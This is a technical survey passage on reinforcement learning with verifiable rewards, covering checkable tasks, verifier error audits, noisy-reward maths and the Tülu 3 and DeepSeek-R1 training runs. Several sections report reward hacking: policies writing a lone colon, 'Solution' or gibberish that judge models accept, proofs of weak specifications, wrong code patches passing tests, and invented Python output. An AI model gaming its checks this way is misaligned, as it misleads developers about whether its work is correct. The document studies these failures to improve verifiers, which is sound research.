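### Constraints, puzzles and formal proofs

Tülu 3 also rewarded following instructions with constraints that a program can check. If a prompt asks for a description of Paris in exactly three sentences without the word "city", a program can count the sentences and search for the word. Nothing else is checked, so a response that meets both constraints earns full reward even if it is dull or false.

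Many puzzles don't need a stored solution either. The logic set for INTELLECT-3 has 29 kinds of task, including Sudoku, crosswords and Minesweeper. A program can check a completed Sudoku just by comparing it with the given digits and looking for repeats in each row, column and box.

Proofs can be checked automatically if the model writes them in a formal language such as Lean. Lean checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof, so a developer needs a correctly stated theorem but no reference proof. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) names DeepSeek-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as systems that learned from this kind of feedback. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024.

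Stating a theorem formally can be hard. Tan cites a project to formalize a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, in which a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean. If the formal statement differs from the intended one, a model can be rewarded for a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Tan had this problem with programs. He trained models to write in Dafny, a language in which a formal specification states what a program must do and an automatic checker proves that it does. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were partly exploiting weak specifications. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

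After removing vulnerable tasks, Tan trained models that could see the checker's feedback and try again. Their pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the procedure both changed between the runs, so the gap between 58% and 31% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from exploiting specifications.

### Questions written by a model

Because there are so few original sources, developers have good reason to generate new questions, but each one needs a reliable answer. The safest method is to have a program compute it. For example, a program can generate thousands of questions from the template "What is *a* × *b*?" by filling in different numbers, then calculate each answer. DeepSeek's logic set includes questions made from coding problems and their tests, and the tests' recorded outputs can serve as reference answers.

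DéjàQ, which Röpke and colleagues introduced in January 2026, allows more variety. It starts with templates for grade-school word problems, and the model being trained, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, rewrites the questions during training. In one question, a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across. The answer, the time it takes to cover the whole city, is 2,048 minutes.

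Two kinds of rewrite in DéjàQ are meant to preserve the answer. The model can change the setting of the fog bank problem to a scientific experiment, or it can add an irrelevant sentence about fog creeping over the rooftops. In both cases, the reference answer stays 2,048. The third kind changes the mathematics, and the model has to work out the new answer itself. In the published example, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and its speed "decreases uniformly" to half by the far side of the city. The model's answer of 384 minutes is right if the speed falls evenly over time, but if it falls evenly over distance, the answer is about 399 minutes.

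DéjàQ has no outside check on these answers during training. Instead, it scores each question by its *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the model's success rate, and keeps a new question only if it scores higher than the one it would replace. The score is highest at a success rate of 50%. If the reference answer is nonsense, the model never matches it, so the score is zero and the question drops out. To limit the spread of errors, DéjàQ also regularly puts clean questions from the original templates back into the collection.

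Röpke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to estimate the share of generated questions that were invalid. Before training, the share was 22% when the model changed only the setting and 44% when it used all three kinds of rewrite. With trained models, the shares were 36% and 37%. Questions with higher learnability were less likely to be invalid when the untrained model wrote them, as intended, but more likely to be invalid when the trained models did.

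They suspect that a stronger model has more trouble writing new questions that are both valid and challenging, so invalid ones take up a growing share. The fog question suggests how this could happen. A strong model solves clear questions every time, so they score zero. An ambiguous question gets the highest possible score if the model reads it one way half the time and the other way the rest of the time.

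Training helped even with this many invalid questions. With all three kinds of rewrite, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 83.7% on a harder variant of the original word problems. On the competition problems in MATH-500, it went from 68.0% to 69.6%, which is within the margin of error. So RLVR can work despite a good deal of noise in its questions, at least when the test is close to the training material.

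### What the filters leave out

These datasets exclude essays, personal advice, literary criticism and most professional judgment, because no reference answer could determine whether a response is right. DeepSeek trained R1 on such requests with learned reward models, using 66,000 prompts for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. A later section describes graders that judge the approach as well as the answer, which can handle some of these requests.

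The filters also remove a lot of mathematics and science. *AceReason-Nemotron* excludes proofs, questions with several parts, questions with long or complicated answers, and questions that refer to figures or aren't in English. *Prefix Sliding* removes questions that contain words such as "How" and "Explain". Applied literally, this filter would discard "How many primes are there below 20?", which has one right answer, 8.

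Datasets with images bring back some of the questions that depend on figures. *Vero* (2026) draws on more than 250 candidate datasets of visual questions and uses a large vision model to remove questions that are ambiguous, unverifiable or unrelated to the image.

Cleaning also removes questions that can't be answered. The cleaning process for *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, removed about 24% of the original questions, including those that a language model judged to lack the information needed to solve them. This is reasonable when every question needs a reference answer, but a model trained only on solvable questions is never rewarded for pointing out that information is missing. Under right-or-wrong marking, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it.

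## Audits of verifiers: how often answers are marked wrongly

A verifier can mark an answer wrongly even when the question is sound. It may reject a correct number written in an unusual form, or accept code with a bug that its tests miss. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. They found that programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while language models acting as verifiers tend to accept wrong ones. The damage to training depended less on how often a verifier erred than on whether the model being trained could learn to cause the errors.

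### Marking one answer

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2, and a rollout ends with "x = 1/2" in a box. (Prompts for math questions usually ask the model to put its final answer in a box, so that a program can find it.) A rule-based verifier, which is a hand-written program, goes through roughly four steps:

1. It finds the last box and copies out "x = 1/2".
2. It parses the text, reading it as an equation with x on one side and 1 divided by 2 on the other.
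3. It normalizes the result. It drops "x =", removes units and stray punctuation, and turns decimals and percentages into fractions.
4. It subtracts the reference answer and simplifies the difference with an algebra program. If the difference is zero, the reward is 1.

Some verifiers skip most of these steps. The strict verifier in the table only compares the text in the box with "1/2". The lenient one takes all four steps and uses the first value if the box contains several.

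| Reply | Is it correct? | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | rejects | accepts |
| 50% | yes | rejects | accepts |
| 2/4 | yes, unless the question asks for lowest terms | rejects | accepts |
| x = 1/2 | yes | rejects | accepts |
| 1/2 or −1/2 | no | rejects | accepts |

A *false negative* is a correct answer marked wrong, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that a verifier rejects. A *false positive* is a wrong answer marked right, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts. The strict verifier makes four false negatives, and the lenient verifier makes one false positive.

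Real programs differ almost as much as these two. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their value and ran them through four common verifier configurations, collecting 307,420 verdicts. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. The lowest and third-highest rates came from the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings.

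Math-Verify's default settings made no errors on unreduced fractions such as 2/4, while a verifier built on the algebra library SymPy returned no verdict on them. A text-comparison program adapted from one by DeepSeek rejected about a quarter of the answers rewritten from fractions to decimals or the reverse. But most rejections had nothing to do with mathematics. Spaces and punctuation, such as a period after the answer, caused 93% of the failures under Math-Verify's default settings.

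The SymPy verifier also wrongly accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. When the correct answer was smaller than 10,000, it rejected every answer that was off by one.

Models don't write all the forms equally often, so these percentages are not error rates for training. For example, a verifier's inability to handle a period at the end of a boxed answer doesn't affect a model that never writes one there.

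### Correct answers that rules reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the main source on how often verifiers misjudge answers that models actually write. It uses 8,000 such answers to questions from four math training sets. GPT-4o judged which were correct, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

In one audit, three rule-based verifiers checked the answers of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average. On the hardest of the four question sets, they accepted 78% of correct answers. On general science questions, one verifier accepted only 47% of correct answers.

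The 99% figure is the *precision*, not one minus the false-positive rate. If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct and a verifier accepts 86% of those 700, it accepts 602 correct answers. At 99% precision, it also accepts about six of the 300 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 2%.

False negatives were more common for stronger models, apparently because these models solve questions whose answers are harder to compare with the reference answer. The verifier may therefore become less accurate as the policy improves over a long training run.

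*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each problem in a version of Big-Math four times, and the verifier rejected 226,000 of the boxed answers. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 found only one mistake. This figure is a share of the rejections, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The model gave about a million answers in total (four to each of about 250,000 problems), so the verifier probably rejected around 10% of the correct ones.

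The most common cause of marking errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval instead of an inequality.

During training on 5,000 hard questions, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives. Early in training, the verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. So about 15% of the questions produced no signal only because of marking errors. These numbers may have been raised by the selection of questions, which favored those with low pass rates, since a verifier that keeps rejecting correct answers to a question also lowers its pass rate.

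### Language models as verifiers

A language model can judge whether a reply agrees with the reference answer. For example, it can recognize that 3 hours equals 180 minutes without anyone writing a rule for it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on VerifyBench, a test of such judgments, Math-Verify was right 67% of the time and OpenAI's o1 96%.

The same paper shows that this accuracy can be misleading. In one training run, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

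Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such empty replies, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges. These are the average shares that each judge accepted across five sets of questions:

| Judge | Empty replies accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

Llama-3-70B judged 92.5% of VerifyBench correctly but accepted 80.6% of empty replies, such as a lone colon. The results differ because VerifyBench contains the kind of answers that models normally write, not empty replies. For the same reason, the 80.6% figure is a poor guide to how often the judge accepts an ordinary wrong answer. All of these judges are now old, and newer ones may do better on empty replies.

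Two changes made judges much less likely to accept empty replies. In the first, the researchers took 20,000 model answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled them wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty replies. The second change, removing the question from the judge's prompt, worked well for math. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty replies on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. This may help because a judge that sees the question starts solving it and then marks its own solution.

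### Tests that accept wrong programs

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong repairs that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the tests and the start of the correct repair, and asked it to write a different repair that would pass. A repair counted only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the correct one on further inputs.

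By that standard, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a wrong patch. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the average was 57.8%. These figures are the shares of tasks with a loophole that a determined attacker can find, and the tests could still reject nearly all wrong patches from honest attempts.

Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tasks' tests, all from the data used to fine-tune an open coding agent. About 19% behaved differently from the correct repair on a case described in the bug report. After a language model set aside harmless differences, such as the order of a list, 6.9% remained as wrong repairs. One of these handled the exact path in the test as a special case. No person labeled the patches, and two other reviews by models gave a possible range of 6.4% to 10.5% for the share of wrong repairs.

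Code tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59.4% of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. Adding more tests does not necessarily help. Of the tests that a language model wrote to close the loopholes, 61.9% rejected the correct repair.

### Random errors shrink the update

Suppose the verifier's errors are random once the correctness of an answer is fixed. Let $R^*$ be the correct mark, $R$ the verifier's mark, $a$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate. A wrong answer then earns $a$ on average and a right one $1 - b$, which fits in one line:

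$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid R^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\, R^*.$$

Putting this into the policy gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + (1 - a - b)\, \mathbb{E}\big[R^*\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term on the right is zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not change the average gradient. The remaining term is the correct gradient times $1 - a - b$, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) identifies as Youden's index, a standard measure of diagnostic tests. With 2% false positives and 10% false negatives, this factor is 0.88, so the average update points in the same direction but is 12% smaller.

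If the two rates add up to 1, as they do when marks are assigned by coin flip, the marks carry no information and the average update is zero. Some models have still improved with random rewards, as a later section describes. If the rates add up to more than 1, training makes wrong answers more likely on average.

The factor is exact only without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division and large groups, a question with a 25% success rate keeps 89% of its update. A question with a 1% success rate keeps only 52%, because false positives make the marks vary much more than they should. About 69% of the rewarded answers to this second question are wrong, even though the verifier accepts only 2% of wrong answers. Verifiers therefore need a much lower false-positive rate on hard questions than on easy ones.

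If a verifier accepts wrong answers at a known rate $a$ and rejects correct ones at a known rate $b$, replacing the reward $R$ with $(R - a)/(1 - a - b)$ makes the average reward right again. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) develops a correction of this kind with estimated rates. But the correction cannot recover the information lost to the errors, and if the rates are the same for every question, it multiplies the average update by a constant, much like a higher learning rate.

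Experiments with artificial errors generally show that training can tolerate a lot of noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak score on coding tests was 0.892 with both error rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%, although the factor fell from 0.90 to 0.40. These scores come from runs with a single random seed. The peak was still 0.781 with both rates at 50%, where the marks are useless, so the experiment had little room to show a difference. Gupta and Joshi also cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, which the formula does not predict.

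Real errors also cluster by question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight rollouts and reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, though differences in difficulty may explain part of it. A verifier with a false-negative rate of 10% might reject a tenth of the correct answers to every question, or it might reject all the correct answers to a tenth of the questions, perhaps because their reference answers contain words. In the second case, the model gets no useful signal from those questions, and more rollouts don't help.

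### Errors with a pattern

The average reward on a question is always

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(\text{right}) - P(\text{right but rejected}) + P(\text{wrong but accepted}).$$

Training raises the average reward, and it can do so by making the model produce more wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose a model solves a question 25% of the time and answers with only a colon once in 1,000 rollouts, and the verifier accepts 80% of the colons. The colons add only about 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate, so they would be hard to detect in an audit before training. But a colon receives an average reward of 0.80, compared with about 0.25 for a typical rollout. This average advantage of 0.55 makes colons more common as training continues, and a policy that wrote only colons would receive an average reward of 0.80 without solving the question.

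In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal addition and subtraction with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word, even if it was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy leveled off too low. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

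Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a phrase were better or worse than average before training. Common phrases that appeared in worse answers tended to cause collapse, while those that appeared in better answers tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers usually disappeared on their own.

The overall error rate did not reliably predict training results. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below. Accepting only those on one side halved the false positives but made the training results worse, probably because the models learned to err in that direction.

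False negatives that followed a pattern did less harm, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model fooled the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

These errors were planted in a simple task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python exercises. Some runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, and others used about a hundred newer tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new exercises the two groups of runs differed by only 0.20 points.

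Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the newer tests and found that about half were really wrong. The share of wrong programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong outputs. The share probably did not grow because each exercise had its own gap in the tests, so no single trick worked across many of them. Such a trick might still emerge with larger models or longer runs.

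A developer may not notice that a model has learned to get wrong answers accepted, because the reward also rises when the model gets better at answering correctly. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Detecting them requires some independent checks of correctness, such as having a person or a more expensive verifier mark a sample of the model's current answers.

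### Putting a model behind the rules

The usual hybrid verifier applies rules first and has a model check only the answers they reject, because rules seldom accept a wrong answer but models recognize more of the correct ones. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second verifier. It averaged 57.3% on six math benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV, a small verifier that Xu and colleagues built for the same purpose, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer.

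A hybrid of this kind rejects a correct answer only if both parts reject it, but it accepts a wrong answer if either part does. On MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi list false-negative rates of 10.4% for a rule-based verifier and 16.2% for a language model, and false-positive rates of zero and 33.6%. If the errors were independent, a hybrid of the two would have 1.7% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Its factor, which is one minus the two error rates, would be 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the rules alone. The hybrid would improve on the rules only if the model accepted fewer than 9% of wrong answers.

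The rules also don't protect against empty replies. They correctly reject a lone colon, but the reply then goes to the verifier model, which may accept it. Huang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned their second verifier to judge answers more accurately. After about 450 training iterations, the policy began writing a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell.

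The original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier did not cause this problem, although it accepted 23.6% of meaningless symbols in a separate test. The policy may never have found those symbols. xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without reasoning first, accepted almost none of the symbols and remained reliable in training. This may be because misleading replies have more opportunity to influence a verifier that reasons before its verdict.

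For short numerical answers, well-configured rules are hard to improve on, and fixing how they handle periods and spaces takes less compute than running another model. A model is easier to justify when answers contain words, units or complicated expressions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most for training data that was harder to verify.

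### Checks that can only prove an answer wrong

If a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, testing it on the list −4, −9 is a *one-sided* check, because a program that fails must contain an error, but one that passes may still be wrong on other lists.

Checks on agents often miss actions that nobody asked for. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs to include such actions. One task requires an agent to send payment requests to three coworkers. A run that sent one request twice still passed because the tests didn't count the requests. Adding a count fixed this without rejecting any correct run.

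Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured several one-sided checks on the answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Questions | Check | Wrong answers it rejects | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| TACO (code) | public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | format and simple constraints | 34.8% | 73.0% |
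| OlympiadBench (math) | the model looks for errors | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The first three checks never reject a correct answer if the tests and constraints are right. Of the answers the last check rejected, 4.2% were correct. The two code rows have similar rejection rates, but far more of the accepted answers are wrong on TACO, where the model solves fewer problems.

Their method, NOPO, updates only on the rejected answers. It lowers the probability of each one, with a push proportional to

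$$\frac{c}{G} \cdot \frac{2\rho^\beta}{1 + \rho^\beta}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of accepted answers in a group of $G$, and $\beta$ is a setting. The second fraction is 1 at the start of training. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.5 once the answer is a third as likely as under the reference model, so the update weakens. If the check accepts 4 of 16 answers, the first fraction is 0.25. If it accepts none, there is no update, because making bad answers less likely would not teach the model what to write instead.

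At the start of training, this is exactly the negative half of the update without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. NOPO leaves out the half that makes accepted answers more likely. Some of the lost probability can go to other wrong answers, as in the earlier example with 92 and 112.

The results depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. The table gives the percentage of CodeContests problems that the model solved at least once:

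| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

With 16 attempts, NOPO had the best average over five benchmarks, 52.9% compared with GRPO's 48.9%. But with one attempt, GRPO did far better than NOPO on CodeContests, even though about a fifth of the answers the check accepted before training were wrong. On another coding benchmark, NOPO's single-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's.

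Xu and colleagues attribute NOPO's advantage to not rewarding false positives. The advantage could also come from keeping the answers varied, which would help when the model gets many attempts at a problem, even if the tests were perfect. The main comparison includes no run with complete tests, so it can't separate the two explanations. Solving a problem once in 512 attempts is also useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right, and that is difficult in the tasks NOPO is meant for, where no complete check exists.

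## Training reports: what full runs used, cost and achieved

A full training run combines the questions, the verifier and the update rule. Developers usually measure the computing it uses in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). The runs below range from seven GPU-hours on a single consumer card to about seven million. Reinforcement learning on checked answers was a short finishing step in 2024, but by late 2026 it took more GPU-hours than pretraining for at least two large models.

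### Tülu 3's final stage

Lambert and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 models that had already gone through SFT and preference training (DPO). They trained them on 29,946 prompts with three kinds of checkable task:

| Task | Prompts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 7,473 | compare the last number in the reply with the reference answer |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 7,500 | extract the final answer and compare it |
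| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | run a small program written for that type of constraint |

Training used PPO. A correct reply received a reward of 10, a wrong one received 0, and one that hit the length limit before its end-of-text token received −10. The value 10 came from pilot runs, and only its size relative to the KL penalty matters. For the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model, the penalty weight was 0.05, so a reward of 10 had the same effect as a reward of 1 with a weight of 0.005.

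The table shows scores in percent before and after this stage. IFEval tests whether replies meet constraints like those in training. The 405B average covers a slightly different set of tests.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |
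| Average of all tests | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

Most of these gains are small. The biggest is 7.4 points on MATH for the 405B model, but part of it reverses a drop during preference training, which had lowered the model's score from 63.4% after SFT to 59.9%. Compared with the SFT model, the gain is 3.9 points.

The reported 8B gains are probably also a little too high. Lambert and colleagues tested that model every 100 steps and released the version with the best results on MATH and IFEval, two of the tests in the table. Picking the best of many noisy scores raises the reported result even if the later training had no effect. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, but those models tended to do worse on other tests.

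The training recipe drew on smaller trial runs. Runs that started from the weaker SFT model reached the same reward on the training questions as runs that started from a stronger model, but the stronger model usually led to better test scores. Adding a learned reward model's score to the verifier's score made the results noisier. When the KL penalty was weak and the policy moved far from its starting point, the average score across all tests usually fell.

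The final 8B run took 65 hours on 8 GPUs, and the 405B run took 46 hours on 256, or about 11,800 GPU-hours.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Two months later, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a run that used reinforcement learning for nearly all training after pretraining and had no SFT. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward weighted correctness and format equally.

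*DeepSeek-R1* gives these settings:

- Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts.
- The model wrote 8,192 rollouts at a time, enough for 16 updates. The last of the 16 therefore used text from a policy that was 15 updates old.
- The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, and every 400 steps the current policy became the new reference model.
- Rollouts could have up to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, and up to 65,536 after that.
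- Training lasted 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million rollouts.

(The paper equates this with 1.6 passes through the training questions, which does not fit the question counts it publishes.)

Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, the model soon got more than 90% of the easier problems right and stayed at that level. Its accuracy on the hardest category rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

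The AIME result may partly reflect memorization, because the base model's pretraining text extended to July 2024, several months after the competition, and could have included the problems and their solutions. DeepSeek deleted any text that shared ten consecutive tokens with a test question, but acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad contest, is a better test because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. Memorized solutions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

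### Why the answers got longer

R1-Zero's answers grew throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. The simplest explanation is that longer working made a right answer more likely, so rollouts with more checking received above-average rewards more often. The updates then made the tokens in those rollouts more likely, including those that prolong the working. DeepSeek's choice of GRPO may also have helped, because PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token, which adds up over a long answer and can discourage length.

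When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, response length and accuracy both jumped. The old limit presumably cut off some solutions before they reached an answer. So part of the final score depends on a setting that DeepSeek changed by hand near the end of the run.

DeepSeek also counted uses of ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that they rose five- to sevenfold. Longer answers contain more of almost every word, so this is weak evidence that the model reconsidered its work more often for a given length of text. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. This last increase came close to the change in the length limit, so the two may be connected.

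The run took 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $202,000, or about four cents per rollout.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at math but unpleasant to read, so DeepSeek used it to produce training examples for a more usable model. There were four stages, each of which ended in a separate model:

1. **Dev1.** DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct, readable solutions and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more conversational style. People checked the results. The base model was then fine-tuned on a few thousand of these examples.
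2. **Dev2.** Reinforcement learning on checked questions followed, with nearly the same settings as before. An extra reward encouraged the model to stay in one language.
3. **Dev3.** Dev2 wrote several solutions to each of many problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. It fine-tuned the original base model on about 600,000 of these solutions and 200,000 other examples, such as writing and translation.
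4. **R1.** Dev3 went through another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Learned preference rewards applied only in the last 400, because the policy began to exploit them in longer runs.

These are some of the scores along the way, all in percent:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
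| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (following constraints) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1's extra training stages improved programming, instruction following and chat, but did little for competition math. R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and 9.3 points lower on CNMO.

The most surprising result in the table is Dev3's 78.1% on AIME, slightly higher than the score of the model whose solutions it imitated. Dev3's parameters had never gone through reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek made it by starting again from the base model and fine-tuning it. Reinforcement learning was needed to produce the solutions, but imitating them was enough for Dev3 to gain the same ability.

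R1 took another 41,000 GPU-hours, plus 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. This brings the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. The total excludes pretraining and earlier trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model.

### What a single run cannot show

Each stage in the R1 table changed several things at once, so the table alone doesn't show which change caused a gain. The last stage added preference rewards, introduced general prompts and lowered the sampling temperature, which makes the model's output less random. The 25-point gain on AlpacaEval very likely came from the preference rewards, because they target the kind of reply AlpacaEval scores. R1's rating on the programming site Codeforces also rose in that stage, from 1,746 to 2,029, but the cause is less clear.

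R1-Zero is even harder to interpret, because its success could be due mainly to the strong base model, the choice of questions, the large number of rollouts or the loose clipping limits. To find out which, DeepSeek would have had to repeat a 101,000-GPU-hour run several times, changing one of these each time, and nobody does that at full size.

Training reports also concentrate on the version that worked. DeepSeek calls the results of its 30-billion-parameter trials promising but leaves those trials out of its cost table. A reader who sees only the final settings can't tell how many others were tried first. Lambert and colleagues were unusually open about their trial runs and discussed methods that had not reliably helped. But they give the KL weight of the final 70B run as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another, so anyone trying to repeat the run has two values to choose between.

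### Predicting a run from its first half

One remedy is to make many smaller runs that are still large enough to be informative. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for such runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 math questions. They set aside 1,000 of the questions for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each test question 16 times, and they plotted its average accuracy against the GPU-hours used so far.

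To these points they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used and $R_0$ is the starting accuracy. $A$ is the ceiling, the accuracy that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A recipe can be better because it has a higher ceiling or because it approaches its ceiling with less compute.

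Suppose two recipes both start at 0.20. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and $B = 2$. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.70, a midpoint of 8,000 and $B = 1$. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 8,000 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 32,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 64,000 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

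With these invented numbers, anyone who stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe for a long run. Khatri and colleagues saw real curves cross like this. For example, small batches gave better results than large ones early on but worse results later.

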